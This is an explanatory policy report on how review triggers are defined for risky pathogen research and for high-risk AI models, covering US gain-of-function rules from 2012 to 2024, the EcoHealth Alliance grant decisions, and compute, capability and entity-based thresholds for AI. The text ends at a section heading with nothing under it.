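# What triggers review: definitions of risky pathogen research and of high-risk AI models

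## Why does review begin with a definition?

Some scientific and technical work could seriously harm people far from where it happens, so governments and research funders examine certain projects for danger before they fund them, permit them or allow their release. Two fields where they do this are research on pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other agents of disease) and the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In both fields, officials write a definition, look closely at whatever falls inside it, and leave the rest to ordinary rules or to none.

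### The basic terms

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new or stronger property. Caltech's *How Do Scientists Engineer Microbes, and What Are They Used For?* describes a harmless example, in which scientists insert the human insulin gene into a bacterium so that it makes insulin for use as a medicine. The phrase took on a more negative sense after 2011, when people applied it to two studies of H5N1 bird flu that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), later US policies have used the phrase narrowly, for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

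People still confuse the two meanings of "gain-of-function." A rule that said only "review all gain-of-function research" would require review of the bacterium that makes insulin. In Live Science's *Trump admin wants to curtail 'gain-of-function' research*, virologists complained that blanket restrictions could slow work on cancer therapies and crops. Federal definitions had changed over the years, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote its own for *High Risk Research* (2026). Its definition covers even research that removes a trait from a microbe, if the change could raise the risk of illness or death in people.

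*Dual use* describes anything that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology as examples. Since 2012, US policy has used a narrower term, *dual use research of concern*, for life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to do serious harm.

A *foundation model* is an AI model that has been trained on broad data and that people can use for many tasks. The models behind general-purpose chatbots are examples. Training means running huge amounts of text or other data through the model while adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

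### Sorting first, weighing second

Review runs in two stages. A *trigger* is the rule that decides whether anyone reviews a project or model. Reviewers then weigh harms against gains in a *benefit-risk assessment*, but only for the cases the trigger selects.

Both stages appear in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A scientist who wants federal money must first determine, and attest in writing, whether the planned work meets the definition of "dangerous gain-of-function" research or of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may not fund the first category. For the second, the scientist and a committee at the research institution write a full assessment of risks and benefits, and a single federal review body reads it and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. Work outside both definitions gets no such assessment.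 The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, but the audit checks only whether the scientist sorted the project correctly, not whether its benefits justify its risks.

Review begins with a definition partly because weighing the risks and benefits of every project would be slow and uncertain. The 2026 policy gives the review body a target of 90 days per case. The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers doubt such an assessment can reliably settle whether risks outweigh benefits, since the data are limited and people differ in how much risk they tolerate. Others reply that scientists in other fields assess risk with incomplete data all the time. There is also a legal reason to start with a definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category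 of product without some way to tell whether a given product belongs to it.

Review can stop a hazardous project only if the trigger flags it. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals in a year, 20 of them hazardous, and the trigger flags 50, of which 8 are hazardous. Even a reviewer who judges every flagged proposal correctly will stop only those 8, and the other 12 hazardous projects will go ahead unreviewed.

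This trigger is reasonably good at picking out hazardous proposals, since 16% of those it flags are hazardous, against 2% of proposals in general. But it misses most of the hazardous projects, and better reviewing can't catch them because reviewers never see them. With this trigger, a perfect reviewer stops 8 hazardous projects, and a mediocre one who overlooks a quarter of the hazards stops 6. If a wider trigger flagged 200 proposals, 16 of them hazardous, the mediocre reviewer would stop 12, more than the perfect reviewer stops with the narrow trigger.

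The wider definition also puts 184 safe proposals under review, up from 42. A trigger can therefore produce two kinds of error, *missed hazards* (the 12) and *needless review* (the 42). Widening or narrowing the same definition to reduce one will usually increase the other. Only a definition that tracks the hazard more closely lowers both.

In practice nobody knows the figure of 20, and one kind of error is easier to notice than the other. Scientists who sit through a needless review know about it and complain, but a missed hazard leaves no record unless something goes wrong. Needless review can also do harm beyond the extra paperwork. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH, said putting the COVID-19 virus on a list of controlled pathogens would have impeded the pandemic response by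 burdening diagnostic and treatment facilities with reports and inspections.

### What a trigger can look at

Rule-writers have tied review to quite different triggers, and two questions help in comparing them. The first is whether the people covered can tell in advance that the rule applies to them. If they cannot, the Institute for Law & AI notes, some will overcomply out of caution and others will break the rule unintentionally. The second is how closely the trigger corresponds to the hazard.

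The Federal Select Agent Program works from a list of pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that possess, use or transfer them must register with the government, pass background checks and accept inspections. This rule is highly predictable, because a laboratory knows which agents it holds, and the listed agents are dangerous. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, a study of the programme for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged it a success overall. They counted about ten entities that had lost permission to work with listed agents, at a time when about 300 entities were registered. They criticised the list for covering only pathogens already known to be dangerous and missing those a laboratory might newly engineer, which they regard as the larger threat. They prefer the Canadian system, which keeps a list but also requires a licence for potentially dangerous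 work on novel engineered pathogens.

Some rules depend on an experiment's expected outcome, whatever the starting material. This targets the hazard much more directly, but it makes the rule much less predictable, because somebody has to forecast the result. The 2017 HHS framework applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use certain enhanced pathogens. GAO found that the framework did not explain how to interpret "reasonably anticipated", so agencies could read it differently and HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO recommended that HHS write a standard, but as of December 2025 it had not. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites the same phrase as an example of a vague test applied by non-experts. For pathogen data, it calls for rules that name the viral families, data types and quantities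 covered, so that similar cases are treated alike.

A trigger is meant to save review work, but an outcome trigger can reduce that saving. Crop regulators have had this problem with rules based on a new plant's traits instead of the technique that produced it. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques*, a comparison of national systems, lists among the drawbacks that officials may have to examine individual applications just to learn whether the rules apply.

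Some definitions use an input quantity, which for AI is usually training compute. A *compute threshold* covers any model trained with more than a fixed number of FLOP, such as the 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes such a threshold as a "regulatory trigger" for identifying models that deserve greater scrutiny. Compute is attractive because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for its risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful capabilities and burden evaluators with many large, harmless ones. It recommends compute as a first filter at best.

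Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that thresholds based on training computation are even predictable. Jurisdictions may differ on whether to count computation repeated when a developer restarts a failed training run from an earlier checkpoint, or computation used to generate artificial training data. A company near the threshold has a reason to prefer whichever rule keeps it below.

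**A measured capability.** Instead of counting inputs, evaluators can test what a model does, for example whether it helps a novice make a weapon. Capability is a less indirect measure of risk than inputs are, and it remains useful when efficiency improvements let developers build strong models with little compute. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies writing their own safety rules have mostly taken this approach. But a developer generally cannot measure a capability until the model exists, so it is hard to predict whether a model will trigger review when a company is deciding whether to build it. Good tests are also difficult to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous capability brings in the regulator, a developer has a motive not to look, and it seems to me that better tests would not remove that motive.

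Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies instead of models, for instance any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. Companies know their budgets, so they can easily predict whether the rule covers them, and budgets change more slowly than model designs. The rule can also address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as careless handling of a secret algorithm or sabotage by an employee. However, spending is a very indirect measure of hazard. The rule would miss a small company with a dangerous model and would cover a rich company's harmless models along with its others, at least for the purpose of deciding who answers to the regulator.

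Pathogen rules have long had a rough counterpart in the source of funding. Several US policies bind only federally funded research. The Congressional Research Service quotes an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Those policies miss any hazardous project there, however well they define the danger.

Sometimes an official names the cases that need review. When the White House paused funding for certain pathogen studies in 2014, an NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying the projects it believed the pause covered. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can likewise designate a model as posing systemic risk. Because the official may consider anything relevant, a designation can match the hazard as closely as the official's judgement allows. However, researchers and developers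 have little to tell them whether their work is covered until they receive a notice that settles the question.

Many actual rules combine two of these triggers, and they cover more when the triggers are joined by "or" than by "and". The Institute for Law & AI traces this through successive drafts of SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early draft covered models that exceeded a compute threshold *or* had comparable performance, so that the bill would not miss hazardous models as training grew more efficient. The final draft covered models that exceeded the threshold *and* a minimum training cost, to avoid needless review of cheap models once computing prices had fallen.

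### Why compare pathogens with AI models?

People who write about AI policy have looked to biology for some time. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended studying how governments had handled older dual-use technologies, including their failures. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) rewrote the categories of dual use research of concern to fit AI systems that generate text. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) still points to biosecurity for lessons on controlling technologies that could cause severe harm.

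Anderson-Samways and Acharya give the most explicit reasons for the comparison. Governments are short of AI expertise, the risks are hard to forecast, some may arise during development, before a product's release, and the technology moves quickly. Dual-use biology shares each of these features to some extent. It also has a longer record, so one can see what happened to a definition after officials had used it for a few years.

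Review of pathogen research and review of AI models differ in what the reviewer examines. A grant proposal describes an experiment that nobody has yet done, so the reviewer has to guess at the result, but a refusal can keep the experiment from happening, at least with that funder's money. A trained AI model already exists, so evaluators can run it and measure what it does, but anyone who holds the file can copy it. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, a sceptical commentary on AI regulation, stresses that governments find the spread of software very hard to control. If a reviewer finds a model dangerous after its developer has published it for download, nobody can recall the copies.

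## How did US policy define risky pathogen research from 2012 to 2024?

US officials defined risky pathogen research five times between 2012 and 2024. The definitions differ in which pathogens and experimental results they cover, and in how likely those results must be. Scientists and biosecurity experts argued over the wording each time because a few words could move a whole group of projects into or out of review.

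### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The first definition came out in March 2012, while experts were arguing over whether journals should publish two studies that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals. Under the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), a project counted as dual use research of concern if it met three conditions. It had to involve one of 15 named agents or toxins, including the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the anthrax bacterium, highly pathogenic bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. It also had to produce, aim to produce, or be "reasonably anticipated to produce" one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. Finally, the funding agency had to judge that the results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health,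 agriculture, the environment or national security.

Three years later the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the federal government, reviewed the policy in a working paper. NSABB (2015) said the list of agents made clear which projects came under oversight, but called the policy's other steps "inherently subjective". The list included only two influenza viruses and neither of the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS. A scientist could therefore plan to produce any of the seven effects in a MERS virus without meeting the definition. The Federal Select Agent Program did not list MERS either, though some agencies voluntarily identified their MERS projects and managed the risks.

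### A rule for one virus

In November 2012 HHS drafted a separate rule for deciding whether to fund more work like the two disputed H5N1 studies. The rule would have covered proposals likely to yield H5N1 viruses with "enhanced transmissibility, enhanced pathogenicity, and/or altered host range", according to NIH's slides on the draft, *A Path Forward* (2012). Pathogenicity is the ability to cause disease, and host range is the set of species a virus can infect. The draft exempted routine study of viruses found in nature so that laboratories could test new strains quickly.

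Flu researchers objected to this scope at a workshop that December. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the disputed studies, thought the draft was too inclusive to work, according to CIDRAP News' *H5N1 researchers question proposed HHS funding framework* (2012). Kawaoka feared that too many proposals would need department review, slowing a field in which each small result builds on the last. Tom Inglesby, who then ran the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, doubted that the delayed research was worth its risks. Inglesby argued that scientists had sequenced only a small fraction of wild viruses, and that it was unclear what any country would do differently if it found one that matched a laboratory strain.

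HHS moved towards the flu researchers' position on scope. Government Executive's *U.S. to finalize avian flu funding policy in weeks* (2013) reported that Kawaoka had suggested covering only research that sought to increase airborne transmissibility. The final framework of February 2013 came close to that, covering proposals that might generate H5N1 viruses transmissible among mammals by respiratory droplets. It no longer covered projects expected only to make the virus deadlier or only to widen its host range.

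HHS also loosened one of its conditions for funding. The draft had required evidence that nature could produce the same virus "in the foreseeable future", and critics had asked what evidence would be enough. The final version required only that the virus could arise through natural evolution.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official who presented the framework, said the agency had narrowed it in response to this feedback. "I don't think we can really remove that element of judgment," Patterson said of the remaining grey areas, as quoted in CIDRAP News' *Feds unveil new policies for 'dual-use' H5N1 research* (2013). Patterson also thought that both disputed studies would probably have been funded under the framework, but with more scrutiny first. A department-level review would add three or four weeks, so the dispute over scope was largely about which projects would face that delay. HHS soon extended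 the framework to a second bird flu virus, H7N9. In a later draft report, NSABB (2016) still called it "quite narrow" because it covered two influenza viruses and one experimental outcome.

### The 2014 funding pause

A series of safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 reopened the question of how to define risky research. None of them involved gain-of-function experiments, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), but they made it easier to imagine an accident with an enhanced virus. The 2012 definition addressed a different worry, the deliberate misuse of results.

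On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses if officials could reasonably anticipate that it would give such a virus "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route". In questions and answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said it chose these viruses because they threaten human health and spread easily through the air, and that "influenza" meant any influenza virus, including strains that are not highly pathogenic.

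The words "and/or" made either property sufficient, so a project expected only to make a virus deadlier was covered again. "Enhanced" meant enhanced relative to the starting virus, so making a mild virus somewhat less mild counted, however far the result was from being able to cause a pandemic.

Under the exemptions, scientists could continue testing natural viruses and monitoring influenza unless the work was likely to increase transmissibility or pathogenicity. Computer modelling and work on isolated genes were also exempt because neither produced an infectious virus.

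Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, which also reported that the pause had left many researchers unsure how to proceed. The NIH institute for infectious diseases at first read the wording broadly and paused more projects than it eventually found to qualify. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that assessed the risks and benefits of gain-of-function work for the government, told NSABB that many researchers had stopped work for fear that the pause covered them. Officials had expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but it lasted until 19 December 2017, when NIH issued its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

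### NSABB's "research of concern"

The government had asked NSABB to advise on that permanent policy. Its working group heard repeatedly that "gain-of-function" covered many kinds of study and that most were harmless, so it defined a subset called "gain-of-function research of concern". This was research that could reasonably be anticipated to generate a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent (causing severe disease) in humans. NSABB expected this definition to exclude the vast majority of gain-of-function research.

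NSABB dropped the list of agents, so a project with any pathogen could qualify. But its test for outcomes was much stricter than the one in the funding pause, because the resulting pathogen now had to be dangerous in itself, not merely more dangerous than the starting virus. The board also limited the category to human pandemics and left threats to animals and crops to some later process, although the 2012 list had included the viruses that cause foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, a cattle plague.

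Members of the public criticised this definition from both sides when the board met to finalise it in May 2016. Rocco Casagrande, also of Gryphon, said it did not fit well with the firm's findings on viruses that evade immunity. NSABB's own draft supports his complaint. It reports that Gryphon had placed immune evasion among the highest-risk changes for coronaviruses and influenza, alongside greater transmissibility and pathogenicity, and that in some strains even a moderate increase might be a concern. The two-part definition does not include immune evasion as a criterion, although a virus that escapes existing immunity would presumably spread more easily.

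Casagrande's colleague Corey Meyer worried about needless review and suggested exempting small changes that make an already dangerous natural pathogen no worse, and changes that make a laboratory strain more virulent but no more so than its wild relative. Two months earlier, the American Association of Immunologists (AAI (2016)) had told the board that it largely favoured the draft recommendations, with some concerns.

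In a 2015 working paper, NSABB had discussed a "threshold approach", in which studies above a set level of risk get extra scrutiny, and had cautioned that any chosen threshold might stop being appropriate as risks changed. It therefore recommended collecting data on laboratory incidents and adjusting the policy over time.

### The 2017 definition, word by word

In January 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned the board's category into guidance for federal agencies and gave it a new name. OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) speaks of "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", in a definition meant to capture the same activities. The guidance did not bind agencies. HHS put it into practice that December, in what people call the P3CO framework, and was the only agency to do so, according to the Congressional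 Research Service. Under HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), a potential pandemic pathogen has to meet both of these conditions:

- among people, it is "likely highly transmissible" and also likely to be able to spread widely and out of control;
- in people, it is "likely highly virulent" and also likely to lead to "significant morbidity and/or mortality", meaning a good deal of illness, death or both.

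A potential pandemic pathogen counted as enhanced if it resulted from enhancing a pathogen's transmissibility, virulence or both. HHS reviewed a proposal if the funding agency determined that it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen. "Transfer" and "use" made this broader than NSABB's "generate", because they also covered a laboratory that received an enhanced pathogen made elsewhere.

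The 2017 definition excludes projects mainly by requiring that a pathogen be both transmissible and virulent, and partly by requiring that it be "highly" so. For example, a project might be expected to make a very easily spread influenza virus ten times as deadly, so that it kills one in 1,000 of the people it infects instead of one in 10,000. The 2014 pause would have covered that project because the virus would become more pathogenic. Under the 2017 definition, a funder could reasonably leave it out, because a virus that kills one person in 1,000 is hard to call "highly virulent". Yet if the virus infected a third of the world's population, it would kill about 2.7 million people.

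The Congressional Research Service gives an estimated US fatality rate of 1.1% among COVID-19 cases, compared with about 60% among people known to have caught H5N1 in the early 2000s. The board may have found "highly virulent" a natural phrase because its task had grown out of a dispute over H5N1. The virus behind COVID-19 looks mild compared with H5N1, but it easily meets the requirement of "significant morbidity and/or mortality".

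There is still a reasonable case for requiring both high transmissibility and high virulence, since a deadly pathogen that barely spreads will not start a pandemic and one that spreads but causes only colds will do little harm. But this requirement excludes pathogens with a moderate fatality rate, which can kill a very large number of people if they infect enough of them.

The two conditions use "likely" four times without giving a number. Suppose it means a better than even chance, and a reviewer gives a planned virus a 60% chance of being highly transmissible and an independent 60% chance of being highly virulent. The virus meets each condition, but the chance that it has both properties is only 36%, so a reviewer who asked whether the project would probably produce a pandemic pathogen would answer no. Officials could defend judging the conditions either separately or together.

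"Reasonably anticipated" applies to the project as a whole, and HHS never explained how to interpret it, as GAO complained. If a funder takes the phrase to mean "more likely than not", a project with a 10% chance of producing a pandemic pathogen needs no departmental review, even though twenty such projects would be expected to produce two. If the phrase covers any outcome that nobody can rule out, almost any alteration of a respiratory virus qualifies. The working group had warned in its draft that it may be very difficult to predict worrying findings from a proposal, so no wording would catch every such project. Still, the choice between those readings greatly affects how many projects get reviewed, and the framework left that choice to the agency that wanted to fund the work. Similar wording later mattered in the dispute over coronavirus research that NIH had funded through the EcoHealth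 Alliance.

Three exemptions narrow the definition further. The framework never counts pathogens circulating in nature or recovered from it as "enhanced", "regardless of their pandemic potential". A team may therefore collect a dangerous wild virus and grow it in a laboratory without coming under the framework. The other two exemptions cover surveillance and vaccine work. During the 2014 pause, surveillance was exempt only if it did not involve making a virus more transmissible or more pathogenic. In 2017 HHS based the exemptions on the purpose of the work, so they applied even when scientists modified those properties.

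Vaccine developers often need strains that grow fast, and HHS gave the production of such strains as its example. Complaints from 2012 probably also played a part. At the December 2012 workshop, Nancy Cox, then head of the influenza division at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the halt to H5N1 research was delaying work on whether scientists could improve the vaccine viruses.

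The seven effects from the 2012 policy reappear almost unchanged in the P3CO framework's instruction that reviewers take "extra care" with projects that might, for example, disrupt immunity or defeat a treatment. But reviewers saw only proposals that a funding agency had already classed as involving an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, so immune evasion could not trigger this review, though it could make it stricter. The 2012 policy and its 2014 companion for research institutions stayed in force, and immune evasion could still trigger a separate review under them if the agent was one of the 15 they covered.

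### Wider terms after COVID-19

HHS asked NSABB in January 2020 to evaluate both sets of rules, but the pandemic interrupted the work until February 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. By then outsiders were pressing for wider definitions. In July 2022 a group of more than 30 experts sent the board, NIH and the White House recommendations for strengthening the rules, according to the Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023). Members of that group praised parts of the board's draft when it appeared in January 2023. Ripon Advance's *McMorris Rodgers* reports that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, used the same draft to argue that the P3CO framework needed to change.

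The draft contained 13 recommendations. One was to merge the rules for dual use research of concern with those for enhanced pathogens. Another was to widen the pathogen definition to any engineered virus that could overwhelm the health care system, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that had long criticised NIH. The group added the argument, which the board did not spell out, that COVID-19 had shown a virus of low virulence can kill millions if it spreads well enough.

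Wider terms meant more work for universities, which would have to identify the additional projects. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC 2023) warned that some institutions might shut down lines of research they lacked the capacity to review, while others might set their threshold for review too high and miss the chance to add safeguards. It acknowledged that institutional review could be faster than federal review. The Center for Health Security (2023), commenting on the proposed merger that October, replied in effect that researchers' convenience was only one interest among several. It argued that officials should also give due weight to the safety of the world's population, because pathogens cross borders.

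OSTP published the merged policy in May 2024, with two categories. Category 1 expands dual use research of concern to include every agent and toxin on the Federal Select Agent Program's list, where the 2012 policy named only 15. Category 2 covers a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential" and revises the 2017 definition in several places. The Congressional Research Service quotes both parts of the new definition. A pathogen with pandemic potential is one "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" that "would likely cause moderate to severe disease and/or mortality" in humans. It belongs in Category 2 if it results from experiments that enhance transmissibility or virulence or "disrupt the effectiveness of pre-existing immunity", such that it "may pose a significant threat" to public health, the functioning of health systems or national security.

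The new definition drops both uses of "highly". A pathogen must still both spread widely and cause disease, but moderate disease is enough. The imaginary influenza virus that kills one person in 1,000 would therefore be much more likely to trigger review than in 2017. The definition also addresses Casagrande's objection about immunity, eight years after it was raised. It applies "regardless of its progenitor agent", so a project can't avoid review on the grounds that it starts from a harmless virus.

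People who would have had to apply the new terms found them hard to use. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop of 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in October 2024. Participants supported the policy's aims but could not tell from its wording what it covered, and one said that those responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". They expected two universities with the same rules to classify the same project differently, and they asked for sharper definitions and worked examples. The workshop did not test participants on actual proposals, so it is better evidence of their confusion than of how many projects they would have misclassified.

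The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that directed agencies to revise or replace the policy, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, part of HHS.

### The five policies compared

| Policy | Agents covered | Outcomes covered | Standard of likelihood | Exemptions |
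|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use research of concern, 2012 | 15 named agents and toxins | Any of seven effects, if the results could also be "directly misapplied" | "Reasonably anticipated", for the effect and again for the misuse | Classified research; disrupting immunity with a clinical or agricultural justification |
| HHS bird flu framework, 2013 | H5N1, later also H7N9 | Transmission among mammals by respiratory droplets | "Potential for generating" such a virus | Routine study of natural viruses (in the 2012 draft) |
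| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any increase in pathogenicity or in respiratory transmissibility in mammals | "Reasonably anticipated" | Natural viruses and surveillance, unless the work would enhance the virus; modelling; isolated genes |
| P3CO framework, 2017 | Any pathogen | An enhanced pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans | "Reasonably anticipated" to involve a pathogen "likely" to have both properties | Natural pathogens; surveillance; vaccine development and production |
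| Merged policy, 2024 | Category 1: all select agents and toxins. Category 2: any pathogen | Category 1: dual use research of concern, enlarged. Category 2: wide spread with at least moderate disease, after a gain in transmissibility or virulence or a loss of existing immunity | Category 2: "likely" to spread and cause disease; "may pose" a significant threat | Category 2: natural pathogens, since the pathogen must result from experiments |

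## Why did NIH judge that the EcoHealth Alliance coronavirus grants fell outside pandemic-pathogen review?

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied diseases passing from wildlife to people. From 2014 NIH paid it to investigate bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH staff decided in 2016 that this work fell outside the funding pause, and in 2018 that it also fell outside the P3CO framework, mainly because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people. As a result, no department-level panel weighed the work's risks against its benefits. Critics thought NIH should have considered what the altered viruses might become.

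Nobody has proved the origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. NIH (2021) states that the viruses in the EcoHealth study were too genetically distant from it to have been its source.

### The 2016 query

NIH awarded the grant, "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence", on 27 May 2014, five months before the funding pause began. Over five years, the grant provided $749,976 for the Wuhan institute's share of the work, according to NIH (2022).

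In May 2016 EcoHealth's annual progress report described chimeras, hybrid viruses that combine parts of different coronaviruses. The Wuhan laboratory had already made two from bat viruses related to SARS, and EcoHealth planned others based on MERS. On 28 May the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that ran the grant, replied that one of the project's aims appeared to fall under the pause. It withheld the next year's money and gave EcoHealth 15 days to say whether the work was covered and why (NIAID 2016).

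The pause compared a modified virus with its starting virus, but NIAID asked whether the two existing hybrids were more dangerous than the natural SARS virus. That made it easier to answer no, because a hybrid could be much more harmful than the bat virus it came from and still be milder than SARS.

Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, replied on 8 June. The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021) describes his reply, based on congressional staff's notes on the correspondence. He argued that the hybrids differed too much from the SARS virus to come under the pause, and that their parent virus "has never been demonstrated to infect humans or cause human disease". He also cited earlier research suggesting that such hybrids would be no more harmful in animals.

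According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the reply cited a study published three months earlier but left out the study's contrary conclusion that viruses of this group could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent.

According to the same article, which is based on emails that the campaign group obtained in a lawsuit, the grant's programme officer sent a summary to more than a dozen colleagues who advised on the pause. Linda Lambert, who headed NIAID's respiratory diseases branch, replied that the SARS-like hybrids were "technically not covered by the pause". Lambert saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS hybrids, but thought Daszak had "all the right stoppages in place". Several others wrote that they had no concerns.

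After the approval went out, one official wondered whether the Federal Select Agent Program, which listed the SARS virus, might also cover a hybrid containing a SARS gene. A colleague thought a single gene should be acceptable if it was not the sole cause of disease, and nobody checked with the programme.

### The duty to stop and report

NIAID approved the work on 7 July 2016, finding that the hybrids were not reasonably anticipated to be more pathogenic or transmissible in mammals. The approval required EcoHealth to stop all experiments with any hybrid that grew more than one log (ten times) better than its parent strain, and to send NIAID the data. Daszak had proposed nearly the same rule in the June reply. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a long-standing critic of such research, told The Intercept that this was like letting a pupil set and mark their own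 homework.

The pause and the P3CO framework both required officials to predict a result. The condition relied on a measurement instead, so nobody had to settle what "reasonably anticipated" meant before work could start. But it depended on the researchers to take the measurement, recognise its importance and report it. It also treated growth as a proxy for danger, although neither policy's definition mentions growth.

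When the P3CO framework replaced the pause, NIAID reassessed the grant. On 5 July 2018 it told EcoHealth that the hybrids were not subject to the new framework either, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). This decision relied on a forecast. Under the terms for the grant's fifth year, EcoHealth now had to notify NIAID immediately of a tenfold increase in growth over natural strains, and further work might then need HHS review.

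NIH concluded years later that the Wuhan laboratory had obtained such a result. According to NIH, scientists tested whether the spike proteins that natural bat coronaviruses use to enter cells could bind to a human receptor in mice. Mice infected with one hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. The Intercept reports that at one stage the hybrid reached 10,000 times the parent's level.

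### The late report

EcoHealth included this experiment in its fifth-year progress report, which it submitted on 3 August 2021, though it was due in September 2019. NIH had terminated the grant in April 2020, then reinstated and suspended it three months later.

EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *An Evaluation of the Evidence Surrounding EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.'s Research Activities* (2024), a report by the House Republican majority's staff, rejects that account. It cites testimony from an NIH official whose office searched the system's activity logs and help-desk records and found no sign of a lockout that prevented submission. The inspector general also found no evidence for EcoHealth's claim. NIH was also at fault because it did not ask for EcoHealth's overdue report until July 2021, although departmental policy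 required it to follow up within 30 days of the deadline.

EcoHealth denied breaking the condition. It said it had described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, in April 2018, and that nobody at NIH had responded. It also argued that the measurements counted copies of viral genetic material, some of which could come from dead virus, and that the difference between the viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute, dismissed this as "hairsplitting" because all viral growth eventually levels off.

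The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that a line in an annual report did not count as immediate notification, but found that NIH had never defined how or how quickly EcoHealth should notify it. NIH could not establish whether the two reports described the same experiment. It asked for the laboratory notebooks, but the Wuhan institute did not supply them.

Daszak's defence is awkward for NIH because, if EcoHealth did report the enhanced growth in April 2018, NIAID already had the evidence when it decided in July that the hybrids fell outside the P3CO framework. If EcoHealth did not report it, NIAID made that decision without the one result that might have changed it.

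### The audit, the suspension and the debarment

The inspector general's January 2023 audit covered three NIH awards to EcoHealth, none of which NIH had referred to HHS for review. NIAID staff reviewing a 2020 award for work on viruses in Southeast Asia noticed a reference to possible enhanced pathogens, asked EcoHealth for details and concluded within about a week that the proposal did not meet the criteria. They again added a requirement to stop and report. For the third award, on Nipah virus in Bangladesh, NIAID told the auditors that the application was out of scope but gave them no further documents showing that it had considered a referral.

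The auditors did not decide whether any of these classifications was right because they considered that a scientific question beyond their expertise. But they noted that NIAID's procedure told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a proposal to its internal committee. They recommended that NIH check whether staff were following that instruction, and NIH agreed.

HHS suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in a memo of 15 May 2024, cited in a letter from Senator Ernst's office (2024). In 2025 it barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal research funding for at least five years. According to U.S. Right to Know, the grounds for the suspension were poor oversight of the Wuhan experiments and the failure to stop and report. HHS was therefore penalising EcoHealth for its conduct under the grant, which does not show that NIH should have classified the research differently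 in 2016 or 2018.

### NIH's argument and its critics

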